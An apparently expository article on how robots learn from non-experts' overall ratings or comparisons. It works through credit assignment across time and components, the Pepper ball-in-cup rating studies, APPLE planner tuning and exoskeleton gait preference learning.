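# Learning from non-experts' judgements of a robot's overall behaviour when the faulty component is unknown

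## What an overall judgement says, and what it leaves out

A household robot sent to fetch a mug can come back without it for several reasons. Its vision software may have mistaken a bowl for the mug. Its language software may have matched "my mug" to somebody else's. The planner may have chosen a path blocked by an open dishwasher door, or the fingers may have closed a centimetre too high. The owner sees an empty gripper, so she can say that the robot failed, but usually not why.

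Her verdict is still useful. In *reinforcement learning*, a machine tries things, receives a numerical score and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the score. Good rules for household tasks are hard to write, but a person who recognises a good result can supply the score directly. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe such feedback as conveying the "goodness" or "badness" of behaviour. However, a single score covers everything the robot did and all of the robot's parts together.

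An *overall judgement* is a rating, success label or comparison that a person gives to a whole attempt at a task, or to a stretch of one. A complete attempt is an *episode*, which many papers call a "roll-out" or "trajectory". A *non-expert* knows what the task should achieve but not how the system works inside or how it learns. A surgeon, for example, can be a non-expert about the robot in her operating theatre. The online workers who gave commands to a simulated robot in *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) were also non-experts, because they knew nothing about the robot's design. A *component*, or module, is a part of a system with its own input and output, such as a vision module or a planner. The *policy* is the rule or network that chooses the system's actions, whether or not it divides into components.

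### Credit over time and credit over components

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each cause contributed to a good or bad result. In *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, Schmidhuber (1990) asked, as a single question, which component of a network contributed to a failure, when, and how. Researchers often study these parts separately. For example, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) covers only time, and explicitly excludes how blame is shared among the parameters of a network or the members of a team.

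Assigning credit over time means judging the successive actions of an episode, usually with a *value function*, a model that predicts from the present situation how well the rest of the episode will go. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance of success as the hand nears the mug, and 20% after the hand knocks the mug sideways. The *advantage* of an action is how much better or worse it turned out than the value function predicted, so the knock has an advantage of minus 50 percentage points, and training makes it less likely. In symbols, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is the value of situation s and Q is the value of taking action a in it. Because a person can watch only a limited number of episodes, some systems also train a *reward model* on her judgements to score behaviour that no person has judged.

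Credit over components is credit assigned to the parts that produced the behaviour. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) gives backpropagation as the standard example, which starts from the error at a neural network's output and works backwards to calculate how much each internal connection contributed. Backpropagation needs an unbroken chain of suitable arithmetic from the output to the connection, and a robot whose vision network feeds a conventional planning program generally has no such chain.

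Finding the moment of failure does not settle which component failed. If the mug slips in the twentieth second, the cause may be weak finger control at that moment or a bad estimate of the mug's position in the first second. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested software agents that revise a robot's policy after seeing it fail. On a task of hanging up a tool, an agent with feedback only on whole episodes kept revising the final reach, and success on held-out trials was 7%. Feedback on the state before and after each step exposed an earlier error, and success rose to 90%. How much an overall judgement leaves out depends a good deal on the task, however. In a syringe-packing task, whole-episode feedback was enough to reach 90%, because a syringe lying across the mouth of the container makes the mistake obvious.

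### Two robots that succeed equally often

Suppose fetching a mug takes two steps, perceiving the right mug and then grasping it. Robot A perceives the right mug in 60% of attempts and grasps it in 70% of those. Robot B perceives the right mug in 70% of attempts and grasps it in 60% of those. If a perception error always ruins the attempt, both robots succeed in 42% of attempts (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42).

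| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives the right mug | 60% | 70% |
| Grasps it, once perceived | 70% | 60% |
| Succeeds | 42% | 42% |
| Perception failures per 100 attempts | 40 | 30 |
| Grasping failures per 100 attempts | 18 | 28 |
| Success if perception were perfect | 70% | 60% |
| Success if grasping were perfect | 60% | 70% |

More success labels do not help distinguish A from B, because each attempt by either robot succeeds independently with probability 0.42. Even a million labels would fit both robots equally well, along with every other pair of perception and grasping rates whose product is 0.42, including perfect perception with a 42% grasping rate. Yet an engineer who can repair only one component should choose perception in A and grasping in B. The wrong choice would leave the success rate ten percentage points lower than the right one.

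The easiest way to tell the two robots apart is to look at an intermediate result. Even without training in robotics, the owner can see whether the hand went to the right mug. If she reports that as well as the outcome, about 150 attempts will be enough to tell which robot she has, with roughly a one-in-twenty chance of a mistake.

Counting failures by component can point to the wrong repair, though. Of Robot B's 58 failures in 100 attempts, 30 begin in perception and 28 in grasping, so a simple tally puts perception first, although repairing grasping would help more. Perception can fail in any of the 100 attempts, but grasping can fail only in the 70 where perception succeeds. The relevant figure for grasping is therefore its success rate after correct perception, 42 out of 70. *NovaPlan* (2026), which describes a robot system that plans with generated video, assigns each failed action to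 the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. That rule is sensible for a single failure, but ranking repairs by the raw counts it produces would put Robot B's repairs in the wrong order.

A second person could instead mark the right mug on a screen, so that the grasping software receives a correct position every time. This is *component substitution*, which means replacing one component's output with a corrected one and judging the whole system again. A then succeeds in 70% of attempts and B in 60%, and telling those rates apart with the same confidence takes about 240 attempts.

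Substituting something worse can be much less informative. *AEL* (2026), on a software agent made of a planner, tools and a memory, includes a method that swaps a module for a default version and credits the module with the resulting drop in score. Apply that to the two robots with a default that never finds the mug, and both fall from 42% to zero. The same happens with a default that never grasps, so every component of either robot earns 42 points of credit and the tie stands. A default that finds the mug half the time does better, since A then succeeds in 35% of attempts and B in 30%. (The main version of the agent in *AEL* avoids the matter and gives each module a third of the credit.)

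Another option is to change one component and hold the other fixed. A brighter lamp, for example, helps the camera but doesn't affect the fingers. If it adds ten percentage points to perception, A's success rate rises to 49% and B's to 48%. The gain is ten points multiplied by the grasping rate, so in principle the owner can calculate the grasping rate from it. In practice, small changes are a poor way to find a fault when the only measurement is success or failure. Distinguishing 49% from 48% takes some 27,000 attempts, and the owner must also know that the lamp added ten points.

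Real data include a case similar to these two robots. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2025) gave robots instructions about a user's own belongings, placed among lookalikes. They recorded whether each attempt succeeded and whether the robot moved the right object at least once. In simulation, a policy called π0 had similar success rates on two tasks, succeeding in 31.7% of attempts to put a particular camera in its place and 27.8% of attempts with a particular straw cup. But it moved the right camera in only 34.2% of attempts, and the right cup in 80.6%. Almost every attempt that moved the right camera therefore succeeded, compared with about a third of those that moved the right cup.

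Lee and colleagues then added software that finds the user's object, highlights it in the camera image and rewords the instruction to match. The right object now moved in 92.1% of the camera attempts and all of the cup attempts. The multiplication used for Robots A and B gives a predicted success rate of about 85% for the camera, fairly close to the measured 92.1%, but only about 34% for the cup, where the measured rate was 75.6%. The highlighting evidently did more than correct the choice of object. It may also have steadied the later movements, or some of the earlier "right object" attempts may have been accidental nudges. Either way, the two steps could not be cleanly separated. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, call one source of such trouble *entanglement*, meaning that a component's effect on the result depends on how other components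 behave.

### Improving without knowing the cause

A robot can improve before anyone knows which component is faulty. A developer makes a small change to the whole robot, asks people to rate the old and new versions, keeps whichever they rate higher, and repeats. For Robot A, one extra point of perception adds 0.7 points of success and one extra point of grasping adds 0.6, so this procedure keeps changes that help perception, the more useful component to improve, slightly more often.

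Learning from overall judgements takes many trials. Detecting an improvement in success rate from 42% to 42.7% takes tens of thousands, so the method needs bigger changes, fewer adjustable settings, or judgements that carry more information than pass or fail.

Researchers have measured this trade in neural networks. In *weight perturbation*, a computer nudges all of a network's connection strengths at random, checks whether one overall score improved, and moves each strength along its nudge in proportion to the improvement. Over many trials, the useful nudges coincide with better scores and the rest average out. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) cites results by Züge and colleagues for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. After 50,000 updates, the network reached 92.3% accuracy with weight perturbation, compared with 97.7% with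 ordinary training, which assigns credit to each connection.

That is a respectable result for a method with no attribution step, but a computer supplied the scores in batches of 1,000, which is more than any robot's owner would have the patience to give. The problem gets worse with size because the time such methods need to find a direction of improvement grows in proportion to the number of quantities they perturb, according to *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025). Blind adjustment from human ratings is therefore plausible for a planner with eight settings but not for a network with billions of connections, at least if each connection has to vary independently.

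### Modular and end-to-end systems

All this assumes that the robot has separate components that can be faulty. In a *modular* system, vision, language, planning and control are separate programs, and an engineer can inspect what passes between them. An *end-to-end* system, such as π0, is a single trained network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements.

Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, compared the two designs directly. Their modular robot arm, assembled from existing vision models, a planner and a controller, succeeded in 98 of 165 attempts. An end-to-end network called π0.5-DROID succeeded in 55. In a separate run of 173 trials with the modular system, they traced all 55 failures to a source:

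- 31 to grasping
- 13 to errors in the reconstructed shapes of objects
- 6 to the model that identifies objects and interprets the instruction
- 5 to the planner

They note that such tracing is difficult with an end-to-end policy. The tracing also required people who knew the system, and even they had to interpret what they found. Many of the grasping failures persist because the robot plans once and then moves without looking again, so the best repair might be to have it look again rather than to improve the grasp predictor.

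The modular design was not better at everything. In one simulated scene, it failed in all ten tries to put a banana into a bin because it models objects as if their hollows were solid, while the end-to-end network succeeded in nine.

An end-to-end policy has no designed boundary between seeing and grasping, so assigning credit to components has no obvious meaning. Backpropagation can still adjust every connection if it has a training signal for each action. The remaining problem is to produce that signal, which requires assigning credit over time. π0.5-DROID works at 15 steps a second, so a half-minute attempt contains about 450 steps, and the owner's "no" applies to all of them.

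Researchers can sort an end-to-end policy's failures without examining its internals. In *PACE-Bench*, Ta and Le (2026) used simulator data to find the first required stage, such as making contact or holding the object, that was missing from each failed attempt. Depending on the policy, between 14.5% and 25.7% of the failures fitted no stage. Ta and Le rightly call their labels "behavioral rather than causal", because a missing grasp can come from poor vision as easily as from poor finger control.

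The two designs can also be combined. Lee and colleagues put an object finder in front of π0, and because people can check its output, they could separate failures of identification from failures of control. In the simulated tests that included the camera and the cup, 21.4% of the remaining failures came from highlighting the wrong thing, and the other 78.6% happened with the right object highlighted.

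### Three responses

Designers who have only an overall judgement of a system have responded in three ways. The simplest is to change the system and keep the versions people prefer, without trying to identify which component is at fault. This suits systems with few settings, but the engineer still doesn't learn what was broken.

Another response is to use a value function or a reward model to turn one overall judgement into a signal for each action or short stretch of behaviour. This is the natural choice for end-to-end policies. In a modular system, it may show when the behaviour went wrong but still leave several components as possible causes.

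The remaining response is to identify the faulty component. This requires information beyond the overall judgement, which can come from further questions that a non-expert can answer, from substituting components, or from a program that examines the system's records. *Failure attribution* means naming the component or step that caused a failure. *Error routing* means sending the failed case to that component, so that people can label it and engineers or an automatic process can retrain the component. Both depend on the person having judged the attempt correctly. For example, an owner who does not notice that the robot has brought her a neighbour's identical mug will report a success.

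## Star ratings that taught a robot the ball-in-cup game

Ball-in-cup is a children's toy in which a ball hangs on a string from a cup. The player swings the ball up and tries to catch it in the cup. In *A User Study on Robot Skill Learning Without a Cost Function*, Vollmer and Hemion (2018) asked people with little or no experience of robots to teach the game to Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. The participants gave each attempt between one and five stars and had no other way to influence the robot. After every ten ratings, a computer adjusted the 150 numbers that shape the movement of Pepper's arm.

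Pepper improved without a diagnosis of its errors, but it had 150 numbers to adjust, which is much closer to a planner's eight settings than to a large network. The credit problem was also narrower than for the mug-fetching robot. Pepper wore a blindfold, so vision could not be at fault, and all 150 numbers belong to the component that moves the arm. The star ratings did not show which joint had moved wrongly or at which moment of the swing.

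### How 150 numbers make a swing

Pepper's swing was a *dynamic movement primitive*, a formula that produces a movement from a starting position, a final position and a list of adjustable numbers. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026) describes it as a spring and damper with an added push, called the *forcing term*. For the elbow, the spring pulls the joint from its starting angle towards its final angle, and the damper slows it down, as a door closer slows a door. By themselves they produce a smooth, simple movement. The forcing term turns this into a swing by pushing the elbow one way or the other during the movement.

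For each joint, Vollmer and Hemion's version is

ÿ/τ = α(β(g − y) − ẏ) + v · (g − y₀) · h(x)

Here y is the joint's angle, ẏ its speed and ÿ its acceleration. The starting angle is y₀, the final angle is g, and τ sets the pace. The part with α and β is the spring and damper. The forcing term is h(x), where x is a clock that runs from 0 to 1 during the movement. The gate v fades from 1 to 0, switching the pushes off near the end so the spring can bring the arm to rest in its final position. Even a bad set of pushes therefore leaves the arm where it should be, which is useful when a computer changes the pushes at random.

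The forcing term for each joint consists of 30 small models, each of which dominates one short stretch of the movement. To get a first version, the researchers guided Pepper's arm through a swing by hand and fitted the models to the recording. They then froze everything except one offset per model, which raises or lowers the forcing term during that model's stretch. The arm has five joints, so there are 150 offsets. The recorded swing had too much momentum, and the ball flew over the cup.

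### Turning stars into a new swing

The computer adjusted the offsets with the *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy*, or CMA-ES, which needs only one score for each attempt. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the general method. Applied to Pepper, one round went like this:

1. The computer starts from the current swing, a list m of 150 numbers.
2. It makes ten variations by adding a random nudge to all 150 numbers at once. In symbols, each variation is x = m + σ · N(0, C), where N(0, C) is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. The step size σ sets how large the nudges are, and the covariance matrix C sets how much each number varies and which numbers tend to vary together.
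3. Pepper performs the ten variations and the participant rates each one. The computer converts a rating into a cost of 6 minus the number of stars, so five stars cost 1 and one star costs 5.
4. The computer ranks the ten variations by cost and averages the best ones, with more weight on the better ranks. The average becomes the new m.
5. It makes the random nudges smaller and starts again.

Eight rounds make 80 attempts.

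A batch of four attempts shows how this assigns credit. Suppose that only one of the 150 numbers matters, the elbow's push in mid-swing, that the current swing sends the ball 70 pixels past the cup in the camera image, and that each extra unit of push adds 10 pixels to that distance. The table gives two ways of rating the same four attempts.

| Attempt | Change in elbow push | Distance from cup | Stars for distance | Stars compared with the previous attempt |
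|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 90 pixels | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 60 pixels | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 70 pixels | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | −3 | 40 pixels | 4 | 4 |

In this example, the computer keeps the best two attempts and weights them two thirds and one third, a simple scheme that Hansen considers reasonable. The star ratings for distance rank attempt 4 first and attempt 2 second. The new change in push is therefore ⅔ × (−3) + ⅓ × (−1) = −2.33, and the ball now lands about 47 pixels from the cup. The elbow's push fell because the attempts with less push ranked highest, even though nobody identified the elbow as the problem. The computer averages all 150 numbers this way at once, and, as in weight perturbation, nudges that don't affect the ball tend to cancel out.

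The computer uses only the order of the ratings. A generous participant who gave 2, 4, 3 and 5 stars would produce the same ranking, and so exactly the same new swing, as would a camera that measured the distances in pixels. The method behaves identically under any change of scoring that preserves the order, which Hansen lists as one of its basic properties. This helps with ratings from untrained people, who may disagree about what deserves three stars.

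If all four attempts get two stars, though, the ratings don't rank them. The swing may still change, depending on how the software breaks ties, but that change won't depend on what the ball did. When scores are equal, Hansen advises stopping and reconsidering how one is scoring. With ten attempts and only five possible ratings, even a careful participant has to rate some attempts equally.

The last column shows a subtler problem, in which the participant compares each attempt only with the one before it. The first attempt gets three stars because there is nothing to compare it with. The next three get four stars for an improvement, two for a setback and four for another improvement. Each rating makes sense as a comparison with the previous attempt, but together they rank the 90-pixel attempt above the 70-pixel one and give the 60-pixel and 40-pixel attempts the same score.

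In this batch the error has little effect. If attempts 2 and 4 share the weight equally, the new change in push is −2 and the ball lands 50 pixels away. But the result depends on the order in which Pepper performs the attempts. If they come in the order 40, 60, 90 and 70 pixels, the 40-pixel attempt gets three stars for coming first, the next two get two stars each because each is worse than the one before, and the 70-pixel attempt gets four for improving on 90. The 70-pixel attempt then ranks first and the 40-pixel attempt second, so the new change is ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × (−3) = −1 and the ball lands 60 pixels away. The same four swings, rated in the same way, produce less than half the improvement that rating by distance would have given.

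### What the participants achieved

Vollmer and Hemion recruited 26 people, aged 19 to 70, around the campus of Bielefeld University and at gyms and children's daycare centres. They told participants the goal of the game but not how the robot would use their ratings. They did not suggest a rating scheme or show participants a successful swing. Each participant rated 82 attempts: the recorded swing, the 80 variations and the final swing. Participants could replay an attempt before rating it.

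For comparison, the researchers ran 15 sessions in which two cameras supplied the costs. A side camera detected when the falling ball passed the height of the cup, and an overhead camera measured the distance between the ball and the cup in pixels.

The robot converged on a successful swing in 17 of the 26 participants' sessions, early in 12 and late in 5. In six sessions it stopped improving too early, and three sessions failed. Two of the 15 camera sessions also failed, so human raters can't have caused every failure.

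| | Cameras | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 15 | 26 |
| Final swing put the ball in the cup | 80% | 61.5% |
| Average distance of the final swing | 14.4 pixels | 21.9 pixels |
| Average distance in the last batch | 25.9 pixels | 27.8 pixels |
| Average number of hits | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| Average attempt at which the first hit came | 27.2 | 28.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but that does not show that the participants were as good as the cameras. The percentages in the table correspond to 12 of 15 final swings against 16 of 26, a gap of about 18 percentage points. With so few sessions, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 9 points in the participants' favour to 46 points in the cameras'. If the true gap were 18 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and a reliable test would need more than 90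 sessions in each group. All five measures favour the cameras, although they overlap too much to count as independent evidence. To show that the two were equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how small a gap they would ignore and collect enough sessions to rule out a larger one.

The experiment shows that most untrained people could teach the movement with star ratings alone. The cameras were also a demanding standard, because the researchers had chosen the frame rate carefully and written extra rules for cases such as the ball disappearing behind the arm. But when the ball hit the rim and bounced away, the cameras measured it after the bounce and recorded a poor attempt. People could see and hear that the ball had nearly gone in, and they tended to rate the attempt highly.

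Eighty attempts were enough to adjust 150 numbers, probably in part because the ball's landing point depended on only a few combinations of them, such as those that reduce the momentum of the swing. The researchers also did preparation that a robot's owner could not do. They recorded the starting swing, tuned the size of the random nudges by hand, and picked a cup big enough that participants would not have to spend long on the last few centimetres.

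### Why some sessions stalled

After the session, the participants described how they had rated, and their answers closely matched the outcomes. Fifteen said they had rated the distance between ball and cup, and all of their sessions succeeded. Four said they had compared each attempt with the previous one, and all of their sessions converged prematurely. Only six sessions in the experiment did so, so the probability that four participants picked at random would all come from those six sessions is about one in a thousand.

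The worked batch suggests a reason, but people described their strategies afterwards, and some of the four may have started comparing because the robot had stopped improving. When a session stalls, the attempts start to look alike, and the last one is the obvious thing to judge against.

One participant gave one star every time, hoping to make the robot try something completely different. The session failed, as one would expect when all the ratings are equal. The participant's intent was sensible, but the method had no way to infer it from the ratings. Other participants gave the same score many times within a batch, and some complained that all the movements looked the same.

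Ratings and measured distances agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.72. Vollmer and Hemion found a significantly higher correlation in successful sessions than in failed ones. The correlation over a whole session is only a rough guide, because the computer never compares attempts from different batches. Someone who rates the early batches low and the late ones high can produce a high correlation while still ranking the attempts within each batch in the wrong order.

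The optimiser probably made the stalling worse. Full CMA-ES enlarges the random nudges when successive updates point in the same direction and shrinks them when the updates cancel out, and Hansen credits this adjustment with preventing premature convergence. Vollmer and Hemion's settings instead multiplied the covariance by 0.8 after each batch, regardless of the ratings. By the eighth batch, the nudges were less than half their original size (√0.8⁷ ≈ 0.46). The documentation of *dmpbbo*, the software library they cite for their method, presents covariance matrix adaptation and this kind of decay as alternatives, so what Pepper ran was not quite CMA-ES.

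A fixed exploration schedule disadvantages participants who need time to develop a way of rating. The robot varies its movements most in the first batches, and if participants rank those movements wrongly, the later variations may be too small to correct the error. Nine participants said they began by rating spontaneously and developed a strategy only later. Vollmer and Hemion suggest using an optimiser with adaptive exploration or telling people about the batches.

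Ten attempts per batch is also fewer than the 19 that Hansen's default formula, 4 + 3 ln n rounded down, gives for n = 150, and he advises against going lower than the default. But with 19 attempts per batch, either the session would have had only about four updates or each participant would have had to give about twice as many ratings. It is hard to say whether larger batches would have been better for Pepper.

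Participants were surprised when Pepper got the ball into the cup and then missed on the next attempt. They had expected each rating to affect the next movement, but the computer waits for the whole batch and then averages, so it does not simply keep a successful swing. Several also wanted to give the robot corrections like "more momentum" or "more to the left". They had some idea of what was wrong with the movement but could not express it in a star rating.

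### Stars compared with pairs

Judging an attempt against the previous one is a problem only when the computer treats the answer as a score. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues therefore asked for comparisons directly in *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (2023). The team included Vollmer and Hemion, and used the same robot and game. This time the movement had 50 adjustable numbers, ten for each joint, and the starting swing fell short of the cup.

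The researchers randomly assigned 30 participants to one of two ways of giving feedback. One group rated single attempts with stars, as before, while the other watched two attempts and chose the better one. A session ended after five hits in a row or after 80 attempts.

The two groups also had different optimisers. For the star ratings, the computer used PIBB ("policy improvement with black-box optimization"). Like CMA-ES, it makes a batch of random variations and takes a weighted average, but according to *Proximodistal Exploration in Motor Learning as an Emergent Property of Optimization* (2017), it calculates the weights from the costs themselves, using an exponential function. The gap between three stars and four therefore matters as well as the order, so generous and strict participants can change the robot's behaviour by different amounts. If all the ratings are equal, the weights are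 still equal and the robot learns nothing.

For the pairs, the computer drew one random nudge, added it to the current movement to make one attempt and subtracted it to make the other. The attempt the participant chose immediately became the new current movement, so 80 attempts gave 40 updates, compared with eight for batches of ten. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers made the nudges shrink at the same rate per attempt, multiplying the exploration rate by 0.95 after each pair and by 0.774 (0.95⁵) after each batch.

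People who compared pairs got their first hit at attempt 19 on average, against attempt 36 for those who gave stars. The ball landed in the cup in 30% of attempts with pairs and 18% with stars. Both differences were statistically significant. The pairs group made half as many judgements per attempt, but session length did not differ significantly, averaging 432 seconds with pairs and 389 with stars.

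The participants did not seem to notice the advantage. Hindemith and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in questionnaires on enjoyment, workload, ease of use, the robot's success and impressions of the robot. The stars group even rated the robot's success slightly higher, at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.7. With about 15 people in each group, this is again weak evidence that the two experiences were the same. But the results do suggest that asking people how well the teaching went is a poor way to choose between feedback methods. The robot eventually learned in most sessions, and each participant had seen only one method.

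### Whether the optimiser explains the difference

The pairs group may have had the better optimiser, since the optimiser changed along with the feedback. Hindemith and colleagues tested this by replacing the people with cameras. They ran each optimiser 30 times, giving the batch method the measured distances and letting the pair method keep whichever attempt came closer.

| | Average attempt at first hit | Share of attempts that hit |
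|---|---|---|
| People, stars in batches | 36.0 | 18% |
| People, pairs | 18.9 | 30% |
| Cameras, batches | 24.1 | 25% |
| Cameras, pairs | 27.9 | 19% |

When cameras supplied the judgements instead of people, the advantage of pairs disappeared. The batch method had a significantly higher share of hits, and both methods produced their first hits at about the same time. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that the pairs group had done better because people are better at comparing attempts than at rating them.

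That conclusion is plausible, and the interviews support it. Six of the 15 people who gave stars said they had changed their strategy during the session, while none of the 14 who answered in the pairs group did. Typically, they first gave five stars for a ball that came close to the cup, and later only for a hit. If the standard changes between batches, the order within each batch can stay the same, but the gaps between ratings, which PIBB also uses, can change. If it changes within a batch, an early near miss can earn as many stars as a later hit. Choosing between two attempts avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a rating scale.

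The camera runs rule out the objection that the pair method is simply better whoever does the judging. They do not fully separate the effect of the people from that of the optimiser, because the cameras gave the batch method exact distances while the people gave it one of five ratings. Some of the stars group's disadvantage may come from squeezing judgements into five levels, and some from the exponential weights that PIBB then applied to them, both of which would have affected even an accurate rater. Frequent updates may also help people in a way that does not apply to cameras, since participants could see the effect of each choice straight away and perhaps better understood how the robot used it.

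Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers could round the camera distances to five levels before giving them to the batch method, which would show how much the coarse scale alone hinders learning. They could also ask people to rate both attempts in a pair with stars and have the computer keep the one with more. If the first hit still took about 36 attempts, the rating scale would explain the slower learning, whereas a result of about 19 would mean that most of the improvement came from the pair method and its quick updates.

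## Tuning a navigation planner from ratings of how the robot drives

Pepper repeated one movement under unchanging conditions, so a single good list of numbers was enough. A delivery robot needs different numbers in different places. It should drive fast across an empty hall, but slow down and consider more ways of turning in a cluttered corridor. Engineers usually tune these numbers by hand for each new site. A passer-by can't tune them but can see when the robot is stuck or driving slowly across open floor.

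*APPLE* (Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning from Evaluative Feedback; Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses a person's judgements of how the robot drives to choose the planner's settings. It belongs to the *APPL* family (2021), which also includes methods that learn from a person who drives the robot by remote control or takes over when it struggles. Wang and colleagues designed APPLE for people who can't or don't want to take the controls, for instance because they are afraid of causing a collision.

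### What the ratings change

The robot was a Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle with a laser scanner. In its navigation software, a global planner draws a route across the map, and a local planner works out how to follow it from moment to moment. The local planner uses the *dynamic window approach*, or DWA. It tries many combinations of forward and turning speed, scores each for its distance from obstacles and progress along the route, and carries out the best. Eight settings control this process: two speed limits, the numbers of forward and turning speeds to try, three weights in the score, and the width of the safety margin around obstacles.

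For the simulated tests, Wang and colleagues gave the robot a library of seven complete sets of settings, including these three:

| | Default | Good in tight spaces | Good in open spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum forward speed | 0.50 m/s | 0.26 m/s | 1.91 m/s |
| Forward speeds tried | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Turning speeds tried | 20 | 44 | 47 |
| Margin around obstacles | 0.30 m | 0.02 m | 0.23 m |

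The ratings teach the robot which set to use where. The planners, the laser scanner and the sets themselves stay fixed.

Each time a person gives a rating, the computer stores it with the current laser scan, the direction of the route and the set in use. Training on these records brings a small neural network's prediction F(x, θ) close to the rating e that a person gave when the robot was in situation x with settings θ. The network takes 721 numbers as input (720 laser distances and one direction) and outputs seven predicted ratings, one for each set. The robot then uses the set with the highest predicted rating.

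Suppose the robot enters a corridor using the fast set and stalls, and the observer presses the "bad" button. Training lowers the prediction for the fast set when the laser scan resembles that corridor, but changes it much less in an open hall. If the predictions for the corridor are now 0.3 for the fast set, 0.5 for the default and 0.8 for the slow set, the robot switches to the slow set.

APPLE maximises the predicted rating at the present moment, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would add up the ratings that follow a choice. Wang and colleagues justify this by assuming that a person already allows for what will happen next. For example, an observer who sees the robot racing towards a narrow exit can press the button before it gets stuck. Maximising the immediate rating avoids the problem of assigning credit over time, but only if the observer has some foresight and reacts quickly.

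### Who gave the ratings

The simulated runs used 250 randomly generated obstacle courses for training and another 50 for testing. The feedback came from a formula instead of a person. In the formula, e = v · cos(g), v is the robot's speed and g is the angle between its heading and the route. A robot moving at one metre a second scores 1 if it heads straight along the route and 0.5 if it heads 60 degrees away from it. The formula gave one score per second and 2.5 million in all. At that rate, a person would need 29 days without a break to give as many.

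Wang and colleagues compared APPLE with the default settings and with two related methods. APPLI learns from a person's takeovers and picks the settings that go with the most similar earlier situation. APPLR learns by trial and error in simulation from a reward that a programmer wrote. The robot drove every test course 20 times with each method. APPLE did better overall than the default and APPLI, however coarse the feedback. When it chose from the library, it did slightly worse than APPLR. A version of APPLE that could set all eight numbers freely was significantly faster than APPLR on 29% of the courses, provided it received exact scores.

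Three levels of feedback worked clearly better than two, and finer scales added little except in the version that set the planner's parameters freely. Buttons for "good", "fair" and "bad" would therefore lose little information, at least if people judged as consistently as a formula does.

In the physical test, one of the authors followed the robot with a game controller. He pressed a button when it drove badly, and the computer counted the absence of a press as approval, twice a second. Training took about 30 minutes and ten runs through a tight obstacle course, which gives some 3,600 ratings, most of them probably silent. Each method then drove the training course and a new course five times. The average times were:

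| | Default | APPLI | APPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | 143.1 s | 79.8 s | 75.2 s |
| New course | 150.5 s | 86.4 s | 83.9 s |

APPLE was much faster than the default, but its lead over APPLI could easily be chance, given the spread between runs. The comparison with APPLI is more informative because both methods used the same library, which came from a person taking over the controls. On the training course, APPLI achieved 93% of APPLE's time saving without any ratings. Wang and colleagues found that APPLE usually fails to learn unless the library already contains reasonably good parameter sets.

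The rater also knew the system and was trying to shorten the journey time, which the experiment measured. A stranger might prefer a slower robot that keeps its distance, or might look away at a phone, which the computer would record as approval. Wang and colleagues say an important next step is a larger study with people of varied expertise and standards.

Some recent systems for tuning planners learn from sources other than non-experts' ratings. *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025) describes a smart wheelchair whose software learned from 109 driving sequences in which experts had adjusted the planner by hand. In *APPLV*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to choose the settings. The model learned from an expert's rules and from APPLR's choices, and then improved through reinforcement learning. Non-experts still have a role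 in *CANINE* (2026), which describes a robot guide dog. Its language model uses remarks such as "too close" to recommend whether the robot should keep nearer to a door or farther from it.

### Choosing the next gait for an exoskeleton

A lower-body exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. Its settings have to suit the wearer rather than a place, and no instrument measures comfort. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) therefore asked wearers whether they preferred each gait to the one before. They used the answers to tune six settings: the length, duration, width and height of the step, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis.

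Their algorithm, LineCoSpar, assumes that each gait has a hidden *utility*, a number for how much the wearer likes it, and that similar gaits have similar utilities. After each answer it updates an estimate of the utilities and of how uncertain each estimate is. It then picks the next gait as follows:

1. It draws a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest estimated utility. Each point on the line is a combination of the six settings.
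2. It takes evenly spaced points on the line as candidates, and adds the gaits for which it already has feedback.
3. It makes one random guess at the utilities of all the candidates. The guess stays close to the estimate where the algorithm is sure and can stray far from it where it is not.
4. The exoskeleton walks the gait with the highest guess.

Choosing by a random guess is called *Thompson sampling*, and it balances trying new gaits against repeating good ones. Suppose the estimated utility is 5 for a medium step, give or take 1, and 4 for a long step, give or take 3. If the guesses are independent and bell-shaped, the exoskeleton tries the long step about 38% of the time. If further comparisons bring the long step's estimate to 3, give or take 1, that drops to about 8%. A short step at 0, give or take 1, would almost never be tried.

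The random line keeps the calculation small. Ten values for each of six settings make a million gaits. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier algorithm on one or two settings at a time. It updated its estimate for every gait after each trial, which becomes impractical at about five settings. With ten points on the line, LineCoSpar's calculation never covers more than 68 gaits in a session of 30 trials.

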